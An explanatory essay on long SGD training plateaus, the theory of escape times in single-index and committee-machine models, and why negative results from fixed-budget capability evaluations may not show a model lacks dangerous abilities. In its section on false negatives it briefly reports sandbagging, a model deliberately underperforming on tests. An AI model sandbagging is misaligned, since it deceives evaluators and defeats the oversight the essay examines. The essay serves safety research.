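# Long training plateaus and what fixed-budget capability evaluations can miss

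## What a plateau is and what an evaluation result claims

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step until the function's outputs come close to the right answers. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are as a single number, where lower is better. A large language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so an average loss of 2.2 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 11%.

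A learning curve plots the loss, or a test score, against the amount of training. Many learning curves slope steadily, but others stay nearly flat for a long time and then change within a short stretch of training. The flat part is called a plateau. Plateaus matter for safety because developers and governments test AI models for dangerous abilities and choose safeguards partly based on the results. A test given during a plateau finds no ability, though the model may need only a little more training to acquire it.

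### Stochastic gradient descent and the shape of a plateau

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way downhill, recomputes the slopes and repeats. In the standard version each step uses the whole dataset. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains it, estimates the gradient from a single randomly chosen example, and a common variant uses a small batch:

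new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss on this example or batch

The learning rate sets the size of each step SGD takes. If it is small enough, SGD ends up near a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves. This result doesn't specify how long SGD takes to get there, and plateaus are a problem because they can make it take a long time.

Much of the theory concerns online SGD, in which every step uses examples the network has never seen. *High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares* (2023) studies this procedure, which it calls one-pass SGD, and contrasts it with cycling through a fixed dataset several times. Because one-pass training never repeats an example, the number of steps also measures how much data the network has used, and memorizing examples does not help the network. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani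 and Hu (2025) trained small networks this way, with 256 new examples at each step, and the training and test losses were nearly identical.

Their main task asked a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to read sixteen numbers, repeat the first, and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The loss barely moved between about step 50 and step 150, then fell quickly to its optimum, and accuracy rose sharply. They used Adam, a refinement of SGD, and got similar curves from plain SGD. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) had earlier seen the same shape, in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, when a network learned to fill in missing entries of a matrix. They changed neither the training procedure nor its settings during training, so the same rule produced both the flat stretch and the drop.

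An invented run that leaves its plateau at about step 10,000 looks like this:

```
loss
 |________________________________________
 |                                        \
 |                                         \
 |                                          \
 |                                           \____________
 |
 +-------+-----------------------------+------------------ training steps
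       2,000                         9,500
```

The two marks on the axis show when someone might save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. An evaluator has only a checkpoint to test.

How flat a loss curve must be to count as a plateau is a matter of convention. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026), a study of an alternative to the standard way of computing gradients, uses a reference loss, which is the loss of a predictor that gives the same output for every input. On a plateau, the smoothed loss must stay within 3% of this reference for at least 50 steps, with accuracy no more than five percentage points above the share of the most common class. The plateau ends at the first logged step with a loss below 90% of the reference. For ten equally common classes, the reference is ln 10, or about 2.30, so the loss on the plateau lies between roughly 2.23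 and 2.37, accuracy is at most 15%, and the plateau ends when the loss falls below about 2.07. This definition covers only plateaus at the level of guessing. It excludes the plateau of Gopalani and Hu's transformer, which had already learned to copy the first number but still failed on the sums.

On many plateaus the gradient stays close to zero for a long time and then suddenly grows. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) describes the general causes as still unclear. Plateaus are much better understood in one family of tasks, where SGD has to find a single hidden direction among very many. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, found that training on these tasks splits into a long search, with almost no visible gain, and a fast descent. The search uses nearly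 all the data in all but the simplest of these tasks, and they calculate its length from the number of dimensions and the structure of the task.

### Why a finding of absence matters

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For dangerous abilities, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, frames the question as what the model enables a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. On this view, an ability is dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm, so a high score on a hard task does not by itself show that an ability is dangerous.

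A finding that a model lacks a capability matters because it can justify lighter safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached certain capability thresholds or that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below them. Anthropic had not settled whether Opus 4 had reached the thresholds, and it released the model under the stricter standard. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks earlier, it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research and development, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder.

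Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because further training, better tools or new ways of using the model may turn a failure into a success. This is right as a point about proof, but it leaves open how often such reversals happen and how much extra effort they take. The value of a negative result depends on the answers to these empirical questions.

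### Training, elicitation and inference budgets

Every score depends on a training budget and an inference budget. The training budget is the compute the developer used on the model before the test. The inference budget is the compute the model may use to produce its answers, which evaluators often count in tokens.

The elicitation budget is the effort evaluators put into bringing out a model's best performance. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models, and its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists carefully crafted prompts and access to external tools among the ways to do this. Another is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Elicitation can change a score greatly even when the model's weights stay the same. Barnett and Thiergart recount that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a kind of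 memory bug) in a cybersecurity benchmark. After a project named Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding (the software through which it works), it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts.

Training uses SGD, and so does elicitation when the evaluator fine-tunes the model. Either budget can run out while the loss is still on a plateau. If a task needs 600 fine-tuning steps before the loss starts to fall and the evaluator stops after 500, the evaluator records the same failure as for a model that would never learn the task.

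Evaluators also use the word "plateau" for a score that stops rising as the model writes more tokens during a test. This has nothing to do with SGD, because the weights do not change during the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count a curve as having flattened when, at the largest budget, the score grows by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. They gave six leading models far larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 points on average. On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added about as much, though there were only twelve problems and results differed widely between models. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the gain was 0.3 points, and the curves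 for all six models had flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens.

If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do, as AISI points out in *More compute, more capability*. In its example, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with less than 30 million tokens. The HealthBench curves are flat as tokens increase, but that is no evidence about how another month of training would change the scores. A training plateau also doesn't rule out that the present checkpoint would do better with more tokens.

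### Three claims behind one negative result

Suppose that the invented network above fails a test at step 9,500. A reader of the result may take it to support any of three claims:

- (a) This checkpoint fails under these test conditions.
- (b) It would still fail after modest further training.
- (c) Its later versions will fail.

Claim (a) reports a measurement. To support it, evaluators need enough test questions to rule out luck and an honest account of the prompts, tools and token limits. The claim holds even during a plateau, because the network at step 9,500 cannot do the task under those conditions, however close it is to learning it.

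Whether claim (b) is true depends on when the model is tested. If "modest" means 10% more steps, a model tested at step 9,500 would train to step 10,450, past the end of the plateau, and the claim would be false. At step 2,000, the same 10% would only take it to step 2,200, still deep in the plateau, so the claim would be true. Both tests return the same score, so the score can't show how much of the plateau remains. A claim about further training therefore needs a stated amount of training and some evidence beyond the score.

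Several evaluation frameworks rely on some form of claim (b). METR (2024), an organization that evaluates AI models, suggests a safety margin for abilities that could be unlocked by additional work after training, which might be done by the developer before the next round of tests or by outsiders who have stolen the weights. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a standard "inability argument" that a model is too weak to cause unacceptable harm. Its premises include that the model fails the test tasks even after fine-tuning, that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities, and that the model will keep failing as people modify it during deployment. If a fine-tuning run stops on a plateau, the first premise still holds but the second is false. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* likewise treats a red team, a group that stands in for attackers, as a way to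 set an upper limit on what human adversaries could get out of a model by scaffolding or fine-tuning it. That limit holds only if adversaries don't train long enough to leave a plateau on which the red team stopped.

The number of steps left before the plateau ends may depend on who does the training. Fine-tuning uses different data from the original run, often with many examples of one task. The 500 steps left in the invented run therefore can't be used to estimate how many a fine-tuner would need, which could be far fewer.

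Claim (c) is the broadest. A later version may have had more training of the same kind, or it may be a larger network with new data and methods. Barnett and Thiergart distinguish evaluating an existing model from forecasting future ones, and they object that forecasts assume milder "precursor" abilities will appear first, early enough for the next test to detect them. During a plateau, the score for the ability itself gives no such warning, since a line fitted to all the results up to step 9,500 predicts that the plateau will continue. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that the trend across a family of models may offer some evidence against abrupt jumps. This is more plausible for a quantity that has been changing throughout than for a score that has stayed at chance.

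False negatives can also have causes other than plateaus. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* notes that weak prompting can leave an ability hidden. A model might also deliberately underperform, which Barnett and Thiergart discuss as "sandbagging".

### Emergence in time and emergence across sizes

Researchers often call a rapid rise from near-chance performance "emergence", but the term is unclear unless they specify what the rise is measured against. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) defines emergence relative to a chosen quantity, such as data, compute or the number of parameters.

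The best-known usage concerns model size. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, repeat a standard example in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. These are the final scores of separate networks, so they don't show how any one of them learned, suddenly or otherwise.

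Emergence in time happens within one training run, and is the only kind that the theory of SGD plateaus addresses directly. But the two kinds can be connected. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed small language models of five sizes, with ten runs per size from different random starting weights. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different moments in different runs, and on average earlier in the larger models. Some runs of the smaller models ended without it. If every model trains for the same number of steps and larger ones leave the plateau sooner, the large models pass at the final checkpoint and many of the small ones fail. Someone who compares only those checkpoints could then mistake a difference in timing for a difference in what a given size can do.

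In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found a similar link in bigger models. They tested checkpoints of networks with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on MMLU, an exam with four options per question. All three sizes scored about 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved along the same curve.

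We can't infer from either result that a small model failed because it trained too briefly. Its training may have stopped on a plateau, or a network of its size may be unable to do the task however long it trains. The 6-billion-parameter model scored 1% on addition. Training it for longer would settle the question only if it learned to add, since continued failure would fit both explanations.

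## How long one hidden direction takes to learn

Ben Arous and colleagues calculated how long the search takes for tasks in which the input is a list of d numbers but the right answer depends on only one weighted sum of them. To learn such a task, a network has to find the weights in that sum, which define one direction in d-dimensional space. The length of the plateau depends mainly on how closely the network's starting weights happen to point in this direction, and on how quickly the slope of the loss vanishes as the weights turn away from it.

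### The starting overlap

In a single-index model, the answer to an input x is

y = f(x·v) + noise

Here v is the hidden direction, a vector of length 1, and x·v is the projection of the input x onto it. The function f takes and returns a single number. The theory usually assumes that the coordinates of x are independent standard normal variables, so the inputs alone contain no information about v. In the simplest case, the network already has the right f and predicts f(x·w), so it only has to align its weight vector w, also of length 1, with v. The overlap m = w·v measures its progress, from 0 when the two vectors are perpendicular to 1 when they are equal.

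In high dimensions, a random starting w is nearly always almost perpendicular to v, the direction the network has to find. The squares of w's d coordinates add up to 1, and every direction is equally likely, so the squared overlap with v averages 1/d. The overlap is therefore typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000.

### The information exponent

How much a small overlap helps depends on f. Hermite polynomials make this precise. After a constant, the first four are x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and x⁴ − 6x² + 3. For normally distributed x, the product of any two different ones averages zero, so each picks up a part of f that the others miss. If u_j is the coefficient of the degree-j polynomial in f (with each polynomial scaled to have an average square of 1), the average squared error over all possible examples is

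loss(m) = 2 × sum over j of u_j² (1 − m^j) + noise variance

The information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which u_j is nonzero. When the overlap m is small, higher powers of m hardly matter, and the loss is lower than at m = 0 by an amount roughly proportional to m^k. At m = 0.01, m^k is one hundredth for k = 1 but one millionth for k = 3.

Common choices of f have low exponents. The exponent k is 1 for x, the sigmoid and the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and 2 for x² and the absolute value of x. A small change to f can alter the exponent. For example, x³ − 3x has k = 3, but x³ has k = 1 because it equals (x³ − 3x) + 3x and so contains a linear part.

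### From overlap to escape time

SGD moves the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss, and the slope of m^k is proportional to m^(k−1). Leaving aside the noise in individual examples, the overlap therefore grows, while it is small, according to

dm/dt = c × m^(k−1)

where c is a positive constant that depends on f. If each step changes the weights by δ/d times the gradient, one unit of the time t takes d/δ steps. Solving the equation from a starting overlap m₀ gives the time needed to reach some fixed level, such as 0.3.

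For k = 1, the overlap grows at a constant speed from the beginning and there is no real plateau. For k = 2, it grows exponentially, as m₀e^(ct), and the time to reach a level a is ln(a/m₀)/c. With m₀ = 1/√d this is (ln d)/(2c) plus a constant. For k of 3 or more, the time is approximately

t = 1 / [(k − 2) × c × m₀^(k−2)]

which for a random start is proportional to d^((k−2)/2).

Making the starting overlap ten times smaller adds a constant, (ln 10)/c, to the learning time for k = 2, but multiplies the time by 10 for k = 3 and by 100 for k = 4.

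Most of this growth barely changes the loss. For k = 3 the solution is m = m₀/(1 − c·m₀·t), and the plateau ends at about t = 1/(c·m₀). After half that time, the overlap has only doubled. In 10,000 dimensions, after 90% of that time, it has risen from 0.01 to 0.1. If f is x³ − 3x, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to 1 − m³, so it has fallen by just 0.1%. The loss curve would still look flat, though training for another ninth of the time already spent would end the plateau.

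### Step size and the number of examples

SGD follows the slope on one example at a time, so its errors add up like a random walk. After n steps they have shifted the overlap by roughly δ√n/d. If this shift is much larger than the starting overlap of 1/√d, the noise outweighs the signal, so δ²n must not be much greater than d. For k of 3 or more, the noise-free equation requires about d^(k/2)/δ steps. Both conditions hold only if δ shrinks to about d^(1−k/2), which makes the number of steps about d^(k−1). For k = 3, the small step size raises the number of steps from d^(3/2) to d².

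Ben Arous and colleagues proved theorems that make this sketch precise for a version of online SGD that rescales w to length 1 after every step. The counts below apply to both steps and examples, and omit constant factors.

| k | Example of f | Time t to escape | Effect on t of a tenfold smaller start | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x or x³ | constant | almost none | d |
| 2 | x² | log d | adds a constant | d log d |
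| 3 | x³ − 3x | √d | multiplies by 10 | d² |
| 4 | x⁴ − 6x² + 3 | d | multiplies by 100 | d³ |

With far fewer examples than this, the overlap stays near zero throughout training. Guaranteeing success takes slightly more examples, by a factor of log d for k = 2 and (log d)² for higher k. For k of 3 or more, the lower bound assumes the small steps just described. If δ can be any constant, the argument rules out success only below about d^(k/2) examples. The results also assume a positive starting overlap, which a random start has half the time. The sign doesn't matter for even k, but for odd k a network that starts with a negative overlap first drifts toward zero overlap.

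Once the overlap has reached a fixed level, the rest of the descent takes a number of examples proportional to d, whatever k is. Their simulations in 3,000 dimensions illustrate the difference. Runs with x² and x³ − 3x that started at m = 0.5 both converged within 1.5 million examples and closely followed the predicted path. Runs with x³ − 3x that started at random lasted 90 million examples, most of them spent in the search, and left the plateau at visibly different times.

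*Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) helps explain why hard targets need small steps. It analyzes ordinary SGD, which lets the length of w change, with δ held constant as the dimension d grows. When k is 3 or more and the length of w has settled, the average step pulls the overlap toward zero, and the overlap only fluctuates at a scale of around 1/√d over a number of steps proportional to d. When k = 2, the average step can move the overlap toward zero or away from it. With f = x², it moves the overlap away from zero at every workable step size, unless the noise in the answers has a variance above 4.

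All of this assumes that the network's function suits the target. If the network uses a different function g, each power of m in the loss is multiplied by the product of the matching coefficients of f and g, and the plateau may never end. Ben Arous and colleagues give the example of fitting x² − 1 with a straight line, g(x) = x. The average loss is the same for every w, so SGD wanders indefinitely. In another of their examples, the first relevant coefficients have opposite signs, which makes zero overlap a local minimum. In a third, the network leaves the first plateau but stops at an overlap of about 0.71.

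### Phase retrieval in numbers

Scaling laws such as d log d omit the constant factor, which is needed to predict when a plateau will end. *Escaping mediocrity* (Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2024) calculates it for phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements that lose its sign, which arises in X-ray crystallography and astronomy. Here f(x) = x², so k = 2, and the excess risk (the average loss above the unavoidable loss from noise) is 2(1 − m²).

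Call the learning rate γ, so that a step multiplies the gradient by γ/d, and the noise variance Δ. In high dimensions the overlap follows

dm/dt = m × [4(1 − 6γ)(1 − m²) − 2γΔ]

and one unit of time takes d/γ examples. While m is small, this is exponential growth. Suppose that escape means a relative fall of T in the excess risk. Starting from a squared overlap of 1/d, the squared overlap then has to reach T + (1 − T)/d, and the time this takes is

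t = ln(Td + 1 − T) / [8(1 − 6γ) − 4γΔ]

A larger learning rate makes each example count for more, but it also slows the growth per unit of time, because big steps turn w in random directions. Without noise, growth stops altogether at γ = 1/6. The fewest examples are needed at γ = 1/(12 + Δ), or 1/12 without noise, where the time is a quarter of the logarithm. Multiplying by 12d examples per unit of time gives

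examples to escape = 3d × ln(Td + 1 − T)

With T = 0.1, this is about 13,800 examples for d = 1,000 and about 207,000 for d = 10,000, so ten times the dimension requires fifteen times the data. At a learning rate of 1/120, a tenth of the best rate, the formula gives about five times as many examples.

Halfway through the 207,000 examples, the overlap has grown from 0.01 to 0.056, but the excess risk has fallen by only 0.3%. The overlap therefore shows clear progress well before the loss does, but computing it requires knowing the hidden direction already.

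These counts assume a typical squared overlap at the start, but the starting overlap varies between runs, so the theory predicts a distribution of escape times for any one run. Arnaboldi and colleagues also give a formula for the escape time averaged over random starts. It gives larger numbers, about 17,700 and 245,000 in the two cases, because runs that start very close to zero overlap take much longer than average.

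The randomness that SGD adds during training matters less. In simulations with d = 3,000, it spread out the individual paths but barely changed the escape time. Training needs this randomness only when it starts at exactly m = 0, where the equation above predicts no movement. Noise in the answers with a variance of 1, half the variance of the answers themselves, raises the best achievable count by a twelfth.

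Adding hidden units does not change the scaling either. For a network that averages the outputs of many squared units, the escape time grows as log d and the number of examples as d log d, whatever the width. Greater width reduces the constant by a factor that approaches (12 + Δ)/(2 + Δ), which is 6 without noise. In the example with d = 10,000, an infinitely wide network would need about 31,000 examples instead of 207,000. Most of these calculations keep the output weights fixed. When Arnaboldi and colleagues trained those weights too, in networks of 20 and 50 units, the networks escaped the plateau at nearly the same time.

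### Seeing an example twice

The exponent k limits SGD only if the algorithm uses each answer y in a restricted way. In one-pass SGD, the part of the update that carries information about v is proportional to y, so the algorithm learns about v only through correlations between y and functions of the input. With f(x) = x³ − 3x, y is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree 1 or 2 in the projection, so the signal is weak when the overlap is small. But y³ does correlate with the projection itself, so an algorithm that used y³ would face a problem with k = 1.

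The generative exponent, which Damian and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the smallest information exponent obtainable by applying any function to the answers, so it can never exceed k. It is 1 rather than 3 for x³ − 3x, and 2 rather than 4 for the even function x⁴ − 6x² + 3.

Using each example twice lets SGD transform y without anyone choosing the transformation by hand. In *Repetita Iuvant*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) studied an algorithm that computes two gradients in succession on the same example. The first gradient moves the weights slightly along x, by an amount that depends on y. This shifts the network's output on the same x by an amount that also depends on y. The output shift is substantial even though the weight change is tiny, because the change is multiplied by the squared length of x, which is about d. The second gradient therefore contains y², y³ and higher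 powers, and SGD can follow whichever of them carries the strongest signal.

For every polynomial f, this two-step method needs at most about d(log d)² examples to reach a substantial overlap, and a number proportional to d if f is not even. The proof covers a single unit that starts with favorable signs, which happens half the time, so a network with several units is very likely to contain one that succeeds. In simulations with x³ − 3x, the two-step method needed on the order of d examples, while one-pass SGD needed on the order of d². With x⁴ − 6x² + 3, the two-step method needed on the order of d log d examples, and one-pass SGD needed on the order of d³.

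*Repetita Iuvant* treats the immediate repetition as a convenient model of training for several passes over a dataset. Its authors expect the same effect when many other examples come between the two visits to an example, though their theorem does not cover that case. If they are right, one-pass theory could greatly overstate how long a plateau lasts during fine-tuning that repeats a small dataset. Sparse parities, whose answer is the sign of a product of several coordinates, remain hard even with repetition, though they depend on more than one direction.

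### How large the steps must be

Reusing an example is not enough if the first of the two steps is too small. In *From Information to Generative Exponent*, Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) prove upper and lower bounds, matching up to logarithmic factors, that show how the number of examples needed depends on the size of that step. Below a threshold step size, the higher powers of y are present but too weak to matter, and the algorithm needs about d^(k−1) examples, like one-pass SGD. Above it, the number needed falls steadily as the step grows, until the generative exponent determines it.

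This explains why the best known guarantees for gradient flow on a fixed dataset still depend on the information exponent, even though gradient flow uses all the data repeatedly. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, and with such steps, reusing the data does not lead training to use the answers nonlinearly.

Tsiolis and colleagues also propose an algorithm that never updates the same weights twice on one example. Alternating SGD first updates the output weight with learning rate η, then uses the new value to update w, so the combined update contains y². For f(x) = x³ − 3x, squaring the answers lowers the information exponent from 3 to 2, and the algorithm needs roughly the smaller of d² and d/η² examples. In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs 100 million examples for any η up to 0.01, a million for η = 0.1, and 10,000 for η near 1. In a simulation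 in 50 dimensions, the number of examples also stayed flat at small η and then fell in proportion to 1/η².

A hundredfold change in one setting can thus shorten the search by a factor of 10,000, with the same network, target and inputs. Escape time depends on the whole training procedure, so a time measured under one set of learning rates is a poor guide to the time under another set across the threshold.

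### Bigger batches

Averaging the gradient over a batch of B new examples reduces the noise and allows larger steps. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning and Information Exponents*, found that larger batches reduce the number of steps on the plateau but not the number of examples, as long as B is no larger than about d^(k/2). Within that limit, for k above 2, the plateau lasts about d^(k−1)/B steps and the total number of examples stays at d^(k−1).

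For k = 3 and d = 10,000, as before, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the plateau lasts 100 million steps with one example per step. With a million examples per step, the limit in this case, it lasts 100 steps. With ten million per step, it still lasts 100 steps but uses a billion examples, ten times as many. Raising the learning rate further beyond the limit is counterproductive, because the update then contains a large and erratic multiple of w itself, which disrupts the overlap.

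The correlation loss, 1 − y × prediction, removes this obstacle. It decreases as the prediction agrees more with the answer, and it lacks most of the disruptive term. With this loss, a batch of ten million does shorten the plateau to about ten steps, though it has no such advantage when k is 1 or 2. It works poorly at the end of training because its minimum is in the wrong place, so Arnaboldi and colleagues also tried switching to squared error after the plateau.

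A plateau of 100 steps and one of 100 million steps can therefore reflect the same difficulty. The number of examples is a better measure than the number of steps for comparing runs with different batch sizes.

### Bounds for unmodified SGD

Ben Arous and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds for the d^(k−1) law when one-pass SGD trains a single unit, keeps w at length 1 and takes small steps. The general theorem of Tsiolis and colleagues gives the same rate. Other one-pass methods can need fewer examples. Tsiolis and colleagues cite a variant that smooths the loss before taking the gradient and needs only about d^(k/2), the best possible for methods that rely on correlations with y.

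The earlier analysis requires weights of unit length and small steps, but real training usually has neither. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) largely removes these restrictions. It proves a lower bound for standard SGD, which updates the weights on one new example at a time and does nothing else to them. Standard SGD also needs at least about d^(k−1) examples, or d for k = 1. The bound holds for learning rates up to about 1/√d, compared with d^(−k/2) in the earlier analysis. For k = 3 and d = 10,000, this raises the limit from 0.000001 to 0.01.

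Their proof compares training to a random walk. While the overlap is small, the gradient is almost entirely noise, which lengthens the weight vector about equally in all directions, so the share along v stays near 1/√d. The theorem for two-layer networks assumes normally distributed inputs, the correlation loss, a bounded f, and an activation function such as the ReLU. Because f must be bounded, the theorem does not cover x³ − 3x, but it does cover, for example, x²e^(−x²), which has k = 4 and so requires about d³ examples. A second theorem extends the result to deep networks, including transformers, if the first layer is linear and much narrower than d and rare, extreme gradients do not dominate training. Barzilai and Shamir expect larger batches to reduce the number of steps but not the number of examples. Their bound on the number of examples does not apply to algorithms that reuse data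 or transform the answers.

They also prove that a low information exponent does not guarantee a short plateau. If f is a sine wave and the hidden vector has length √d instead of 1, the answer oscillates rapidly as the input changes. The exponent is 1, but the corresponding coefficient is exponentially small. For large d, a two-layer network whose width is at most polynomial in d then makes practically no progress for exp(d^(1/3)) steps, which grows faster than any power of d. The table's progression from d to d³ holds for a fixed f, a hidden vector of fixed length, and inputs that vary equally in every direction.

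## How hidden units become different, and how data structure changes the wait

When a network has to find several hidden directions, its hidden units, whose outputs the network adds up, usually all start by learning the same blend of those directions. The error then stays almost constant until the units become different from one another, a change called specialization.

### Why the units start out alike

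Physicists study specialization with the soft committee machine, a two-layer network that simply sums the outputs of smooth hidden units. One such network, the student, learns from examples labelled by another, the teacher, whose weights stay fixed:

student output = g(J₁·x) + … + g(J_K·x)

teacher output = g(B₁·x) + … + g(B_M·x)

In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla worked out how the student's weight vectors J change under online SGD. In their model, g is an S-shaped curve, and the teacher's vectors B have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The input x has N independent coordinates (N is called d above), and the learning rate is η/N. The error is half the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs on new inputs.

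With three units in each network, a student that always outputs zero has an error of 0.5. Training quickly reduces the error to 0.0203, where it stays for a long time. On this symmetric plateau, all three student vectors point along the sum of the teacher's vectors, so each student vector has the same overlap, about 0.58, with every teacher vector.

The plateau is low because the S-shaped curve is nearly straight around zero. If it were exactly straight, the teacher's output would depend only on the sum of its vectors, and three identical student units could copy it perfectly. The remaining 4% of the error comes from the curvature and disappears only when each student unit matches a different teacher unit.

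Swapping two hidden units doesn't change a network's output, so nothing in the task determines which student unit should match which teacher unit. Units with exactly equal overlaps would stay alike forever in Saad and Solla's equations. A random start prevents this, because each student vector begins very slightly closer to one teacher vector than to the others. These differences grow exponentially while they are small:

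difference = starting difference × e^(ηα/τ)

τ = (π/2K) × (2K − 1)^(1/2) × (2K + 1)^(3/2)

Here α is the number of examples divided by N, and both networks have K units. The growth time, τ/η, is how long a difference takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). For three units it is 21.7/η, or 217 at a learning rate of 0.1. For large K, τ approaches 2πK, so doubling the number of units roughly doubles the growth time.

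Saad and Solla started their example run with overlaps below 10⁻¹². A difference of that size takes about 25 growth times to reach 0.1, or α of about 5,500 at η = 0.1. The error hardly changes in the meantime because the growing difference has no first-order effect on it. A difference of 0.01 changes the error only on the order of its square, 0.0001.

When the learning rate η is small, the time spent on the plateau is inversely proportional to η. Larger learning rates shorten the plateau but raise the error on it, because the student vectors keep random components outside the space of the teacher's vectors. Above a certain learning rate, roughly 1.8 for three units by Saad and Solla's approximation, the student can't reach zero error.

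The error level of a plateau does not show whether the plateau will end. A student with fewer units than its teacher passes through similar stages but never reaches zero error. For three student units and four teacher units, Saad and Solla's approximation gives a permanent error of about 0.017, close to the 0.0203 at which a student with enough units plateaus only temporarily.

The details depend on the type of hidden unit. Citton, Richert and Biehl, in *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks*, solved the equations for a student and teacher with two ReLU units each. As in the S-shaped case, a larger learning rate made the plateau shorter and higher. The symmetric solution behind the plateau disappeared only at η ≈ 1.2545, and training diverged above about 1.2575, so in this example only a narrow range of learning rates removes the plateau without making training diverge.

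*Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2026) studies the effect of dataset size instead of training time. In its equilibrium theory, networks with many ReLU units specialize gradually once the dataset passes a critical size of at least about 0.57 × N × K examples, while networks with S-shaped units specialize abruptly. The theory doesn't describe how networks change during training, but it suggests that how sudden specialization looks depends partly on the activation function.

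### A formula for the length of the plateau

In 1996, Biehl, Riegler and Wöhler derived an estimate of the plateau's length by a heuristic argument. Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, restate it as

plateau length = growth time × (D − ln σ_J + ½ ln N)

They call the growth time the "escape time", though it is only one factor in the total wait. The initial weight scale σ_J is the typical size of the student's starting weights relative to the teacher's, and D is a constant of order 1. The two logarithms come from the size of the initial overlaps. A random student vector starts with an overlap of about σ_J/√N with each teacher vector, and an overlap of this size needs ln(√N/σ_J) = −ln σ_J + ½ ln N growth times to reach 1.

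Multiplying N by ten adds ½ ln 10, or about 1.15 growth times. Making the initial weights ten times smaller adds ln 10, or about 2.3. These additions are modest, but time in the formula is the number of examples divided by N, so the number of examples also grows in proportion to N. The table uses the growth time of 217 for three units at η = 0.1 and leaves out D, which would add the same number of growth times to every row.

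| N | σ_J | Length in growth times | Length in α | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 9.2 | 2,000 | 20 million |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 10.4 | 2,250 | 225 million |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 11.5 | 2,500 | 25 million |

Increasing the input dimension tenfold therefore requires about eleven times as much data. This is the same N log N growth as for a single direction with an information exponent of 2.

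The formula describes one plateau, but a run can have several. Worschech and Rosenow note that Biehl and colleagues had found multiple plateaus numerically, and that their number depends on the sizes of the two networks and on the learning rate.

### Inputs with structure

So far every input coordinate has varied independently and by the same amount, unlike in real data. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for instance, tend to be similar, so images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. The eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. In Saad and Solla's model, they all equal 1.

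In *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, Yoshida and Okada (2020) asked why plateaus seldom appeared in practical deep learning, even though theory traced them to the symmetry between hidden units, which every such network has. A small network had clear plateaus on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, but another had none on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Yoshida and Okada extended the committee-machine equations to inputs with any covariance and found that the learning curve depends on the covariance only through its eigenvalues.

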